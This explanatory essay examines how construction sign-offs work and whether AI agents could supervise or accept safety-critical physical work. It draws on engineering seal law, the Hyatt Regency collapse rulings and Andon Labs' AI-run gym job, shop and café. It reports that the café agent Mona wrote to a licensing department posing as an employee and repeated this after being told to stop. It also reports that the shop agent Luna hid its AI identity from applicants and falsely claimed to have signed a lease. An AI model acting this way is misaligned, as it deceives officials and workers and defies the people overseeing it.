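# Who signs off when an AI agent supervises safety-critical physical work

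## What a signature does on a building site

In construction, a sign-off is a recorded statement by an authorised party that work is safe or acceptable, which others may rely on. A large building involves many sign-offs. Engineers seal drawings, site supervisors approve trenches for entry, inspectors pass reinforcing steel before concrete covers it, and a public official certifies that people may move in. Most of those who depend on these statements cannot check them, as when a tenant cannot find out how much steel is inside the floor.

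Legislators have so far tied sign-offs to people, backed by companies and public bodies. Software is now taking over some of the work that leads up to the signature. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools to do things such as send instructions or order materials. An agent can plan a concrete pour, watch it through cameras and tell the crew what to do next. Whether it could also sign for the pour depends on what the signature is for, which is easiest to see by following one building from design to occupation. Seattle is a convenient example because the opening chapter of the *2021 Seattle Building Code* sets out each party's duties in a few pages.

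### From the drawings to the first tenant

Suppose an owner wants to put up a six-storey apartment block. The owner signs the permit application and attaches construction drawings, which an architect or structural engineer with a Washington State licence must have prepared or directly supervised. (The city can waive the licence for detached houses and some small jobs.)

A licence is a state board's permission to practise, given to one human being who cannot transfer it to anyone else. The boards of the US states and territories work together through the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, whose *Model Law* (2023) is their template for state legislation. Under the template, an applicant typically needs an engineering degree, two examination passes, four years of progressively harder experience, five references and good character. A firm can obtain its own certificate,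 but it must designate a licensed individual as its managing agent.

A licensed engineer has the right to use a seal, a stamp bearing the engineer's name, licence number and state. In Seattle, the seal and signature must be on every sheet of the drawings before the city issues the permit. Under the *New Jersey Administrative Code*, the seal means that the engineer takes professional responsibility for the document, judged by the standards in force on the day the engineer applied it. The *Texas Administrative Code* requires engineers who share a document to seal it in a way that shows who is responsible for each piece of engineering. In New York, an engineer who alters a colleague's sealed drawing must add a second seal, the date and a specific description of the change, according to *Professional Seals and Signatures*, guidance from the state's education department.

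Engineers may seal only work that they had responsible charge of, which NCEES defines as "direct control and personal supervision". Authorities disagree about how close that supervision must be. *Responsible Charge*, a position statement by the National Society of Professional Engineers, says that an engineer who only reviews finished drawings, with no part in the design, was not in responsible charge of it. But in 1997 a Maryland appeals court let architects seal drawings that they had only reviewed and approved.

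California has the most usable test. Under rule 404.1 of the California Board for Professional Engineers, Land Surveyors, and Geologists' *Board Rules and Regulations Relating to the Practices of Professional Engineering* (2023), the engineer who signs must be able to answer questions from fully competent engineers in the same field about the decisions in the project. The answers must show that the engineer made those decisions, or reviewed and approved them before anyone acted on them. The engineer can make or review the decisions remotely. Caltrans (2022), California's transport department, explained in a memo that responsible charge concerns engineering decisions, not rank in a management hierarchy.

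Practice is looser than the rules. O'Beirne (2024), in *Responsible Charge an Essential Concept for Design Professionals*, recalls the head of an architecture firm who sealed five to ten projects a week, and doubts that one person could properly supervise so many. He also passes on a colleague's account of an engineer who had unlicensed staff apply his seal and signature while he was away. The person in responsible charge of a design, or of one discipline within it, is usually also called the engineer of record, and many firms use the terms interchangeably.

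In Seattle, a city plans examiner reads the drawings and requires corrections where they depart from the code. This is a light form of third-party inspection, meaning a check by a body that neither designed nor built the work. In joint guidance, Washington's associations of building officials and structural engineers describe the review as a check for "substantial compliance" that leaves the designer ultimately responsible (WABO/SEAW, 2020).

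The contractor then builds what the approved drawings show, and the contractor's supervisors look after the crew. US workplace-safety rules rely on a competent person, someone who can recognise hazards and has the authority to correct them at once. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator, requires a competent person to inspect a trench every day before work starts, and the employer must get workers out if that person sees signs of a cave-in. The employer chooses the competent person, who needs no licence or seal.

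Seattle controls construction through hold points, stages that work may not pass until a named party releases it. That party is the building official, who heads the city's construction department, gives approval in writing, and delegates the visits to field inspectors. The inspectors come when the foundation trenches and forms are ready, before the crew pours a slab, when the frame is up, before wallboard hides the insulation, and when the work is finished. The crew must keep reinforcing steel visible until the approval comes. If an inspector finds dangerous conditions, the building official can post a stop-work order on the site, which takes effect immediately.

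Some work, such as structural welding, also needs a specialist to watch it. US cities adapt the model code of the International Code Council. According to the Council's *Special Inspection Manual* (2024), the design professional in responsible charge lists these special inspections and the owner chooses the inspectors. Los Angeles keeps a register of special inspectors and can suspend or revoke a registration under the Los Angeles Municipal Code. The special inspector is therefore independent of the builder but not of the owner, who pays for the building.

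After the final inspection, the building official issues a certificate of occupancy, which must include the official's name. Nobody may live in the building without it. But Seattle does not accept liability for a defective building just because it inspected and approved it, and it puts the duty to comply on the owner and whoever is responsible for the work.

### What the signer risks

If the building fails, the signer can face three separate proceedings. One is professional discipline, in which the licensing board acts against the licence, and it can do so before anyone gets hurt. The NCEES template lets a board fine, reprimand, suspend or strike off an engineer for negligence, incompetence or misconduct. The California board measures negligence against the care that licensed engineers in good standing ordinarily use.

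Disciplinary cases against engineers are rare. *Rules of Professional Conduct* (Evans, 2026), a presentation for the North Carolina licensing board, reports 164 cases in the 2025 fiscal year, 29 percent of them against engineers. That is about 48 cases among some 34,000 licensed engineers, or one for every 700. Discipline must therefore work mainly as a threat, but it does not deter everyone, since 28 of the people and firms in that year's cases already had 42 board actions between them.

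Under civil liability, a client who has lost money or a passer-by who has been injured can sue for damages. O'Beirne explains that the design firm is liable under its contract, while the individual who sealed the drawings is professionally liable for them. Most firms promise to defend and reimburse employees who acted in good faith, so the individual seldom pays alone. A firm can also hire a lawyer for an engineer facing discipline, but the board still decides whether the engineer keeps the licence.

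In a criminal case, the state prosecutes. In Seattle, anyone who ignores the building official's orders can be fined up to $5,000, jailed for up to 365 days, or both, and each day counts as a separate offence. Breaches of the code also carry civil penalties of up to $500 a day. Only a person can serve a jail sentence, though a company can also be fined. All three kinds of proceeding have followed disasters, and the best-known American example of discipline is the courts' treatment of the engineer's seal after the 1981 Hyatt Regency walkway collapse in Kansas City.

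### Five functions of a signature

A signature on a building site, when the system works, does five things.

1. It shows competence. Someone has examined the signer and found them fit to judge this kind of work. The stamp proves nothing by itself, and Evans describes a growing trade in which freelancers on hiring platforms sell drawings under fraudulent seals, often with a real engineer's licence number.
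2. It shows knowledge of this particular work. A brilliant engineer who has never seen the project fails California's question test.
3. It carries power to refuse or stop. North Carolina's engineers must have authority to reject work in progress as well as finished work. If someone overrules them and the public is in danger, they have to warn the client, the employer and the regulator.
4. It exposes the signer to punishment, by a licensing board or a criminal court.
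5. It points to someone who can pay, whether the signer, the signer's employer or an insurer.

Few signatures do all five equally well. The building official has the strongest power to stop work, but an injured tenant can recover almost nothing from the official in damages. The competent person beside the trench knows it better than anyone and can order workers out within a minute, but has no licence to lose. The engineer of record comes closest to doing all five, though an engineer who seals ten projects a week knows little about each one. People therefore already divide the functions among several signers. An AI might also perform only some of them. It might pass the examinations and follow every bolt through the cameras, and the company behind it might have plenty of money to pay damages, but nobody has found a way to take away something the AI would mind losing.

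### Four roles for an AI on site

How much of this an AI disturbs depends on its role.

| Role | What the AI does | Whose sign-off is at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Watches the site and reports, for example that a worker has no hard hat | Nobody's: a human decides what to do about it |
| Adviser | Recommends a plan, a sequence or a repair | Nobody's: the human who adopts the advice signs for it |
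| Director of work | Gives instructions to workers or machines | The site supervisor's or competent person's |
| Acceptor of work | Records that work passes and releases the next stage | The inspector's, engineer's or building official's |

An AI supervisor is an AI agent that directs or checks physical work done by people or machines, as distinct from a tool that only advises a human supervisor. The term covers both the director and the acceptor. A software permission can be all that separates an adviser from an acceptor. Samsami's 2026 preprint, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Construction Projects*, argues that an agent stops being advisory once it is allowed to write records into a project's document system or asset register. For example, an agent that reads photographs of reinforcing steel and drafts comments for the inspector is an adviser, but it becomes an acceptor if it is allowed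 to tick the box that releases the concrete pour, even though the underlying model is the same.

Samsami, a civil engineer at the University of New Haven, also finds that neither the federal bridge inspection standards nor the NCEES model law mentions AI. They limit its use only by requiring a qualified person to do certain work personally. The American Society of Civil Engineers holds in a policy statement that AI cannot replace the professional judgment of a licensed engineer. State licensing boards have begun to add their own guidance.

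The technology for the four roles is at different stages. In June 2026, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents in Construction* (Samsami, 2026) graded each kind of agent by the weight of published evidence. It rated camera systems that spot hazards or track progress as mature. Agents built on language models, which could plan work and instruct a crew, had reached every area of construction but were mature in none. These ratings rest on construction studies going back to 2014, which lag behind the models, so the ratings are a better guide to what people have tried on sites than to what current AI can do.

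Construction firms have taken up AI quickly, mostly for office work. *Dampened Expectations*, the 2026 outlook survey by the Associated General Contractors of America and the software company Sage, drew 951 responses in November and December 2025. In the survey, 61 percent of firms either used AI or planned to invest more in it, up from 44 percent a year earlier. Firms used AI for office and administrative work (45 percent), estimating (23 percent), design or preconstruction (20 percent), and recruitment, training and other personnel matters (16 percent). None of these uses puts an AI in charge of a crew.

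A 2025 Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors survey of more than 2,200 professionals worldwide, which Samsami cites, found much shallower use. About 45 percent reported no AI use, about 34 percent reported an early pilot, and fewer than 1 percent had built AI into the whole organisation.

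## An AI agent that hired and directed manual workers

The clearest public record of an AI directing physical work comes from outside construction. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup founded in 2023, gives AI agents real money and tools and publishes what goes wrong. In 2026, one of its agents hired a man to assemble a gym, another ran a gift shop in San Francisco, and a third ran a café in Stockholm. All three told people what to do, so they were supervisors and not just advisers.

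### The gym

Andon Labs' office agent, Bengt, had email, a computer terminal, internet access, a phone, a camera and money to spend, but could not do physical work, according to Latent Space, which interviewed the founders. When the company told it to get a gym assembled, Bengt searched online for a worker, who arrived by the end of the week. Bengt phoned him with instructions, watched his progress through the camera, paid him ten times the minimum wage and left him a good review.

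Andon Labs said Bengt had made two mistakes by not telling the worker that it was an AI or that it was watching him. When the company phoned him afterwards, he had no complaints and said he had already guessed that Bengt was an AI because the caller had sounded like a bot.

Bengt also accepted the work, as a builder would put it. By paying, it treated the job as finished, based on what it could see through a camera. This matters a little even in a gym, since a badly bolted weight rack can fall on the next user, but no law required anyone to sign off on the rack.

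### The shop

Luna, the agent in charge of Andon Market in San Francisco, had a budget of $100,000 and an instruction to make a profit. When the store opened in April, NBC News' *AI is the boss at this retail store. What could go wrong?* reported that Luna ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and used a cheaper Google model for its voice. By August, the Japanese site TechFeed was reporting that Luna ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so the company may have upgraded the model.

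Luna chose the stock, haggled with suppliers and bought the internet service. It booked the installation for 8 a.m. on a Sunday without asking whether the person it needed there was free. It advertised for staff on Indeed, received more than 100 applications, interviewed about 20 people with its camera off, and hired two. It disclosed that it was an AI only to applicants who asked, on the grounds that this would "confuse candidates". Its first attempt to find a painter led to Afghanistan, probably because it had trouble with a country menu on the hiring site Taskrabbit. It then used Yelp to find a muralist, who did not know at first that the client was a chatbot and later said the job "felt a bit like a scam".

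Luna supervised the shop through still images from a security camera. When one image showed an employee using a phone during a quiet hour, Luna tightened the phone rules in the staff handbook.

Luna was much worse at applying its rules over several months. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that one employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had given warnings and arranged extra training, but it had lost track of the attendance policy it had written. According to TechFeed, that policy required a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days and dismissal for further lateness. Luna had formally recorded only 6 of the 17 late arrivals, and it recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules.

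Luna also had trouble getting people to obey. It once approved a snack run on the company card and then changed its mind, but the employee went anyway (Barmann, 2026, *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*). In Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* (2026), another employee described his supervisor as "a damn near non-entity". Ignoring an instruction like this costs a shop a few dollars, but a competent person who sees the side of a trench begin to move needs the crew to climb out the first time they are told.

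### The café

Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini, took over the Stockholm café in mid-April with a budget of just over $21,000. According to Brooks (2026), in *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish*, its short instructions were to run the place profitably, be friendly, work out the details and ask for new tools if necessary. Mona arranged electricity and internet, obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, opened accounts with wholesalers and hired baristas. It managed them over Slack, often messaging them outside working hours, which is frowned on in Swedish workplaces.

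Mona's best-known errors came from not knowing the kitchen. It ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the baristas said they could not cook them, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. To avoid the problem of fresh tomatoes spoiling, it bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its oddest purchases, including 6,000 napkins and 3,000 gloves, on a shelf for customers to see.

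Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told Brooks that Mona also forgot earlier orders once they fell outside its context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. It missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, and a barista had to come in on his day off for a 5 a.m. emergency delivery.

For sign-off, Mona's most serious error was writing to the alcohol licensing department under the name of an Andon Labs employee, on the reasoning that officials would answer a human faster. The company told it to stop, but it did it again under another colleague's name. On a building site, an agent that wrote to the inspector as the site engineer would be forging a sign-off, and the inspector would have no obvious way to notice.

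Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026) reported in November that the café recorded fewer than 10 purchases on most days and that the agent's computing costs often matched or exceeded the day's revenue. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) described the shop as losing money fast.

### Who held each legal position

In Andon Market's blog post *On Running a Real Business*, Luna, the agent, claimed responsibility for the outcomes: "If this store fails, it's my failure". Luna legally owned nothing, and when Sherwood News asked it about pay, it answered that the shop belonged entirely to Andon Labs Inc. Andon Labs, or a person working for it, was responsible for each step that had legal effect.

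| Step | What the agent did | Who was legally behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Shop lease | Wrongly told a reporter that it had signed | Andon Labs' founders signed |
| Café lease | Read it and drew up a task list | Andon Labs signed |
| Spending | Ordered and paid | Andon Labs opened the bank account and approved large purchases |
| Hiring | Advertised, interviewed and chose | Andon Labs employs the staff, on guaranteed pay |
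| Dismissal | Recommended it | People at Andon Labs reviewed it and carried it out |
| Café permits | Filed the applications | The business that runs the café |
| Swedish labour inspection | Ran the workplace under inspection | Andon Labs, as the employer |

Luna could not have signed the lease. An Andon Labs employee told NBC News that some such documents require a handwritten signature with a notary present, and Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* confirms that the two founders signed. Mona, by contrast, applied for an outdoor seating permit itself through a police website. Unusually, the site did not require BankID, the electronic identity that Swedes use to sign official forms, according to an Andon Labs passage quoted by Willison (2026) in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. The application included a sketch of a street that Mona had never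 seen, and the police sent it back for revision.

Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, says that the café passed its inspection by the Swedish labour authorities (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Lichtenberg does not name the person who met the inspectors. Swedish law requires employers to provide a safe workplace, so a pass means that Andon Labs met its duties, but the inspectors did not license Mona to manage anyone.

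Emrah Karakaya, an economist at Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology, asked Brooks who would be to blame if a customer got food poisoning. EU food law makes the "food business operator" responsible for safety and defines it as a natural person (a human being) or a legal person (such as a company). Here, the operator would be the company running the café. It would be harder to identify anyone at the company who had done something wrong, because the company had deliberately left the decisions to Mona.

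### What EU law says about software that runs a crew

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, is one of two recent EU laws on software that manages people. It places its most detailed duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk, and Annex III lists most of the high-risk uses. Point 4(a) covers recruitment. Point 4(b) covers systems meant for decisions on working terms, promotion or dismissal, for monitoring and evaluating workers' performance and behaviour, and for allocating tasks "based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics".

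The phrase about tasks covers only work allocated by personal traits. An agent does this if it picks a particular steel fixer because its cameras have timed everybody and he is the fastest, but not if it sends a crew to the north end of a site because the concrete will arrive there at ten. The exemption for systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that do a narrow clerical task, never applies to a system that profiles individuals. An AI supervisor that keeps scores on its crew would therefore almost certainly be high-risk.

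Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it while it runs. Those people must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, though they may not manage this in practice.

Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, tell workers before using the system on them, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system endangers people even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and tell the provider. The person assigned to oversight has a role similar to that of OSHA's competent person, but monitors the software rather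 than the trench.

A company such as Andon Labs, which builds an agent and then uses it, would probably be both provider and deployer. The Act defines both as people, companies or public bodies, so an AI cannot be either. A provider or deployer that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large firm.

None of this binds a café or a building contractor yet. The duties for Annex III systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July, postponed them to 2 December 2027.

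The Platform Work Directive is stricter but covers fewer workplaces. EU member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. The directive applies to digital labour platforms, which organise paid work at customers' request through a website or app and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. A person must make any decision to suspend or dismiss a worker. The platform must also assess the risks its software poses to workers' safety, including accidents, and may not use the software in a way that puts undue pressure on them.

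If Bengt had hired its gym assembler through such a platform in Paris, the directive would have bound the platform, and Bengt's owner would have been only a customer. The directive probably does not cover a contractor whose own employees take orders from an AI. The EU's general workplace-safety law does, and it makes employers responsible for their workers' safety whether a person or an AI gives the orders. People who direct dangerous work can also be criminally liable.

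### Why the list covers the crew but not the bridge

Suppose a contractor uses one AI system for two jobs on a bridge repair. It scores the workers and decides where each one works, and it examines photographs of the girders and reports whether the cracks are safe to leave unrepaired. The high-risk list covers the first job but, on the most natural reading, not the second, although a mistake in the second could kill far more people.

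According to the Act's preamble, employment systems are listed because they can affect people's careers, livelihoods and rights, including through discrimination. Most of Annex III likewise covers software that judges people and can lead to them being refused a job, a loan, a school place or asylum. Software that assesses a bridge doesn't fit this pattern, because a bridge has no rights and the drivers who cross it are not being assessed.

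The Act deals with physical danger mainly by regulating AI that is a safety component of products under EU safety law, such as lifts and medical devices. Those products don't include finished bridges. National governments regulate the safety of structures through permits, inspections and licences like Seattle's.

One possible opening is Annex III's entry for safety components in the management and operation of road traffic. It might cover a sensor system that closes a bridge by itself when the deck moves, but probably not software that drafts an inspector's verdict on a girder. The European Commission can add uses to Annex III, but only within the areas already listed, so a general entry for structural judgement would need new legislation.

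### What shop work leaves untested

The Andon Labs experiments show that an AI can find, instruct and pay manual workers, and that a company can take responsibility for it without much legal difficulty. They provide very little evidence about whether an AI could supervise dangerous work safely. About five people worked for a little over half a year, which is about three years of work in total. US construction has roughly 10 deaths a year for every 100,000 full-time workers, so the chance of a death in that much work on an ordinary building site would be about 1 in 3,000. Even if an AI supervisor made the work ten times as dangerous, there would most likely be no deaths.

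The baristas also caught Mona's errors because they knew enough about eggs to spot them. A labourer in a trench often cannot judge the soil, which is why the rules require a competent person. The eggs also stayed on a shelf where everyone could see them, whereas concrete hides the absence of steel within hours, and the defect may not show for decades.

Newer models may well make fewer of these mistakes, and better memory tools would have helped both agents. But Luna's lapse with the handbook is the first one to test for on a site, because a supervisor that loses its list of hold points will let a concrete pour go ahead when it should wait.

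## The Hyatt Regency collapse and the engineer's seal

On the evening of 17 July 1981, between 1,500 and 2,000 people were in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency Hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, during a dance. Shortly after seven o'clock, two walkways suspended above it fell into the crowd, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186. The hotel was about a year old, and its structural drawings carried a licensed engineer's seal.

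The engineer argued that another company was responsible for the part that failed, and that he could not be held responsible for people he had no power to direct. The Missouri courts rejected the argument, and their ruling became the leading American case on what an engineer's seal means. An engineer who seals drawings made by an AI may one day make a similar argument.

### One rod or two

The National Bureau of Standards, the federal laboratory now called NIST, weighed the wreckage, built copies of the failed joints and loaded them until they gave way. It published the results in *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982).

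Each walkway was about 120 feet long and lay across three hollow steel beams. Steel rods hung from the roof and passed through holes near both ends of each beam, and a nut and washer on each rod held the beam up from below. In the original design, six long rods ran from the roof through the fourth-floor walkway and down to the second-floor walkway directly below it. Each beam sat on its own nuts, so each nut held up only its own walkway.

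The hotel was built differently, with six rods running from the roof to the fourth-floor beams and six more from the fourth-floor beams to the second-floor beams, so the lower walkway hung from the upper one. When two climbers hold the same rope, each supports only their own weight. If the lower climber instead holds the upper one's ankles, the rope carries the same load, but the upper climber's hands carry twice as much.

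The designers had to allow for a crowd weighing 100 pounds per square foot, or about 24,100 pounds on one span of a walkway. The span weighed about 16,500 pounds on paper, for a total of 40,600 pounds. Two joints shared that load, so each had to carry about 20,300 pounds (P). With two sets of rods, each fourth-floor joint had to carry the load from both floors, or 2P.

A joint must also be stronger than its design load. The building code required a safety factor of at least 1.67 for every part of this joint, so the Bureau multiplied the loads by 1.67 to get the strength the joint should have had.

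| Fourth-floor joint | One long rod (as designed) | Two rods (as built) |
|---|---|---|
| Design load | 20,300 lb (P) | 40,700 lb (2P) |
| Strength expected under the code | 33,900 lb | 68,000 lb |
| Strength estimated from tests | 20,500 lb | 18,600 lb |
| Share of the expected strength | 60% | 27% |

The joint was therefore too weak before anyone changed it. The original version would still have held that evening, because no joint would have carried more than about 11,500 pounds. After the change to two sets of rods, the most heavily loaded joint carried about 21,400 pounds. People accounted for only 2,500 pounds of this, and the Bureau estimated that at most 63 people were on the two walkways.

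At two of the six joints, the estimated strength was lower than the weight of the walkways alone. They stood for a year, probably because the real joints were slightly stronger than the Bureau's copies. When one joint failed, the others could not take up its load, and both walkways came down. (The Bureau's widely repeated figure of 31 percent compares the load that evening, not the joint's strength, with the expected 68,000 pounds.)

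The Bureau found that neither the steel nor the workmanship played a significant part in the collapse, and that the crew had built what the fabricator's drawings showed. An inspection agency working for the owner had noted in August 1979 that it could not reach the hanging walkways to check their bolts. Better access would not have helped much, because the joints matched the flawed drawings. A camera system that checked every nut against those drawings would also have passed the walkways.

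### How the change got through

Jack Gillum was president of GCE, the structural engineering firm, and his seal was on the drawings. Daniel Duncan, another licensed engineer at the firm, ran the project under Gillum's supervision. The Missouri Court of Appeals described their conduct in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988).

A structural engineer could design a steel joint or leave it to the company that made the steelwork, as long as the drawings made the choice clear. Duncan testified that he had meant the fabricator, Havens Steel Company, to design the walkway joints. But his drawings showed what looked like finished joints and left out load figures that had appeared in his preliminary sketches, and Havens assumed that the engineer had designed them. In *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited*, Rechtien (2014), an engineer and lawyer,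 points out that either company could have designed the joint. Neither did, because the drawings were unclear.

Havens then ran into fabrication problems and asked Duncan to allow two sets of rods. In the usual account this happened by telephone, but the case study *Hyatt Regency Walkway Collapse* describes the communications of January and February 1979 as disputed. The court found that Duncan approved the change without the necessary calculations and assured one of the architects that it was safe. Duncan's lawyers argued that the architect had asked only about appearance, but the court doubted that an architect would consult a structural engineer about that.

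Havens next sent GCE its shop drawings, the detailed drawings that a factory works from. A GCE technician checked the sizes and materials, noticed the change from one rod to two, and asked Duncan about it. Duncan replied that it was "basically the same as the one rod concept". GCE's procedures called for a detailed check of joints like this one, but Duncan did not review the joint or work out what it would look like when assembled. The contractor, the structural engineer and the architect all stamped the shop drawings as reviewed.

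GCE had one more chance to find the mistake when poor workmanship caused the atrium roof to collapse during construction. While investigating, the firm discovered errors in its own drawings. The owner paid it to recheck the whole atrium, and Gillum promised to "personally look at every connection in the hotel". GCE checked only the roof steel, but wrote in its report that "we then checked the suspended bridges and found them to be satisfactory".

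By the time the hotel opened, GCE had vouched for the joint with a seal, an approval of the change, an assurance to the architect, a stamp on the shop drawings and a report. Duncan testified that he had done one of the relevant calculations, but the firm's files had no record of it.

The technician noticed the change. An AI checking the shop drawings would probably have noticed it too, and Duncan could have dismissed its warning just as easily. An independent reviewer, which some bridge projects use, might have insisted on seeing the calculations. The drawing software could also have had a hold point that blocked the release of any joint on which lives depended until someone had filed a calculation for it. A fairly simple AI could do this, as long as Duncan could not overrule it on his own.

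### Why Gillum could not pass the duty on

The state licensing board filed its complaint in February 1984. After 27 days of hearings, the state's Administrative Hearing Commission issued a 442-page decision against Duncan, Gillum and GCE, and the board revoked their certificates. They appealed and lost in 1988.

The commission found Duncan grossly negligent in preparing the drawings and in failing to review the shop drawings. It also found him guilty of misconduct for vouching for the two-rod joint without knowing whether it was safe. It held Gillum responsible for Duncan's failings because he had sealed the drawings. It also found Gillum himself grossly negligent because he had neither reviewed the key drawing before sealing it nor made sure anyone else had. It held GCE responsible for the failings of both men.

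The commission defined gross negligence as conduct showing "a conscious indifference to a professional duty", which is more than carelessness. The court accepted this definition and added that engineers owe more care when a bad design could do more harm. A slip that would be inadvertence in the design of a garden shed can therefore amount to indifference in the design of a walkway over a crowded lobby.

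Gillum and Duncan's main defence was that engineers commonly left joints to fabricators, so the mistake was Havens'. Gillum testified that he had no authority over Havens' employees and therefore could not accept responsibility for their work. It is generally unfair to punish people for things they cannot control, but Gillum's firm had some control because it reviewed the shop drawings and could have refused to approve them.

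The court relied mainly on the licensing statute. In 1978, the statute made an engineer who sealed any plan responsible for the whole engineering project, except for documents the engineer disclaimed in a sealed statement. Gillum had attached no disclaimer. The court also held that a custom that conflicts with a statute is void.

The statute exempted fabricators' employees from licensing, so the board could not discipline them. The court thought it inconceivable that the legislature had wanted engineers to be able to hand responsibility to these employees. It concluded that the engineer who seals a project has a non-delegable duty. The engineer may still let others design a joint but remains responsible for the result.

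Gillum also cited cases about estate agents, in which courts had refused to penalise an employer who was not at fault unless a statute clearly required it. The court replied that Missouri's statute did require it, because it was meant to place responsibility on "a known and identified certificated engineer". In the court's view, engineers accept this responsibility in exchange for the right to practise, and clients pay them to accept it.

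The court sided with the engineers on one point. It struck out a finding of misconduct over Gillum's false assurances about the atrium recheck because the board had never charged him with it, but he still lost his licence.

Rechtien reads the decision as faulting Gillum more as a manager than as an engineer, and he suspects that the scale of the disaster influenced the result. The court did dwell on the danger of the walkways, but its reasoning does not depend on the deaths. It said the engineers could be disciplined once their defective design was in the building, whether or not anything collapsed.

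### Bird, who sealed another professional's plans

In 2001 Landmark, a Missouri builder, hired the architect Allen McInnis to design a warehouse and office. McInnis made changes that the city's planning commission asked for and billed an extra $17,000. He refused to sign and seal the plans until Landmark paid, so Landmark hired an engineer, Bruce Bird, to finish the job. Bird reviewed the plans, did structural and storm-water calculations, altered the roof structure, moved a doorway and sealed every page.

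McInnis complained to the licensing board. Its rules allowed engineers to seal only plans prepared by them or under their "immediate personal supervision", and Bird had never supervised McInnis. The board suspended Bird's licence for three years, although nobody claimed that his plans were substandard.

In *Bruce F. Bird, P.E., Respondent, v. Missouri Board of Architects* (2008), the Supreme Court of Missouri unanimously reversed the decision. It pointed out that the statute used the word "prepared", not "drafted". An engineer who thoroughly reviews a set of plans, recalculates where needed and makes the necessary changes has prepared them, even if someone else drew most of the lines. Otherwise no engineer could reuse a standard detail from a textbook.

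The court also held that the supervision rule covered unlicensed staff, such as drafters, and did not require one licensed professional to supervise another. Bird had taken responsibility for all the plans, including McInnis's part, by sealing them without a disclaimer, and he accepted this.

The two rulings are more consistent than their results suggest. The Supreme Court cited *Duncan* with approval and described the engineers' fault there as a failure to review and check drawings they were legally responsible for. Bird had done that checking. The court said that licensing exists to protect the public, and it saw the complaint against Bird as part of a fee dispute.

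### If an AI had drawn the plans

*Duncan* is the better guide to who would be responsible for an AI's drawings. Like Havens, the AI would be a designer outside the licensing system, and an engineer who sealed its work could not avoid responsibility by showing that everyone in the profession relied on such software.

*Bird* seems more permissive, because an engineer could let an AI draw a whole building and then review and seal the drawings. But Bird did not have to supervise McInnis because McInnis had a licence. An AI has none, so the part of the ruling on unlicensed drafters may apply instead, under which an engineer may seal their work only after supervising it directly.

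Much therefore depends on whether the law treats an AI as a drafter or as a tool. If it is a tool, like a program that calculates stresses, the engineer is considered to have prepared the drawings, and a thorough review may be enough. If it is more like a drafter, the engineer has to be involved during the work. Missouri's *Rules of Department of Commerce and Insurance* (2021) requires the engineer to give the initial direction, supervise each step and, as in California, be able to answer questions about the design. An agent that designed a building overnight and delivered the drawings in the morning would not meet this standard, though one that stopped for the engineer's decision at each stage might.

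An AI that chooses the type of joint is more like a drafter, while one that only checks a joint the engineer has chosen is more like a tool. Missouri's rule does not mention AI.

A defender of AI drawings could use a weak point in *Bird*. McInnis never sealed his plans, so he had not formally vouched for them. His licence showed only that he was competent. If competence is the reason for dropping the supervision requirement, a legislature could decide to drop it for a well-tested AI too, and the engineer who seals the AI's work would only have to review it.

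The review would still have to be thorough. In Missouri, an engineer who takes over a design from a colleague who is no longer available need not redo the drafting, but must create a complete design file, with calculations and building code research. An engineer who treated AI drawings the same way would save drafting time but little engineering time, and many firms will want to save more than that.

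Missouri's rules said that an engineer could not be "employed by the client" solely to review and approve drawings made by unlicensed people. In February 2026 the state's board filed an amendment, *Immediate Personal Supervision* (2026), that deletes the words "by the client". The old wording did not clearly cover an engineer employed by an AI design company only to stamp its output, but the new wording probably would.

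Other changes to the law make the two rulings less certain guides. By 2005, under the Missouri Revised Statutes' *Personal seal, how used, effect of* (2005), a seal no longer made its owner responsible for the whole engineering project, only for the sealed documents. An engineer today might therefore have a better argument than Gillum had against responsibility for shop drawings that someone else, or another AI, produces later. The current statute, as published by FindLaw, has an added sentence requiring engineers to "either prepare or personally supervise the preparation of" everything they seal. *Bird* may still apply, because that sentence keeps the word "prepare".

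*Duncan* also leaves a gap. Gillum was held responsible for another person's conscious indifference. If an AI had approved the two rods without a calculation, it is unclear whether the AI would count as indifferent to its duty, so the board might have to prove that the engineer was indifferent. This would be easy if the engineer had sealed the drawings without looking at them, but much harder if the engineer had run sensible checks that happened to miss the flaw. In that case, possibly nobody would lose a licence. A state could narrow the gap by disciplining engineers for ordinary negligence, as the national template already allows. The court in *Duncan* knew of nothing in the constitution to stop Missouri from doing so.

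### Losing a licence and paying damages

Both rulings are about licences, and neither awarded any money. Peck and Hoch (1985) observe in *Liability of Engineers for Structural Design Errors* that the losses from large structural failures are so great that the parties usually settle before trial, which leaves few rulings on what engineers owe the victims.

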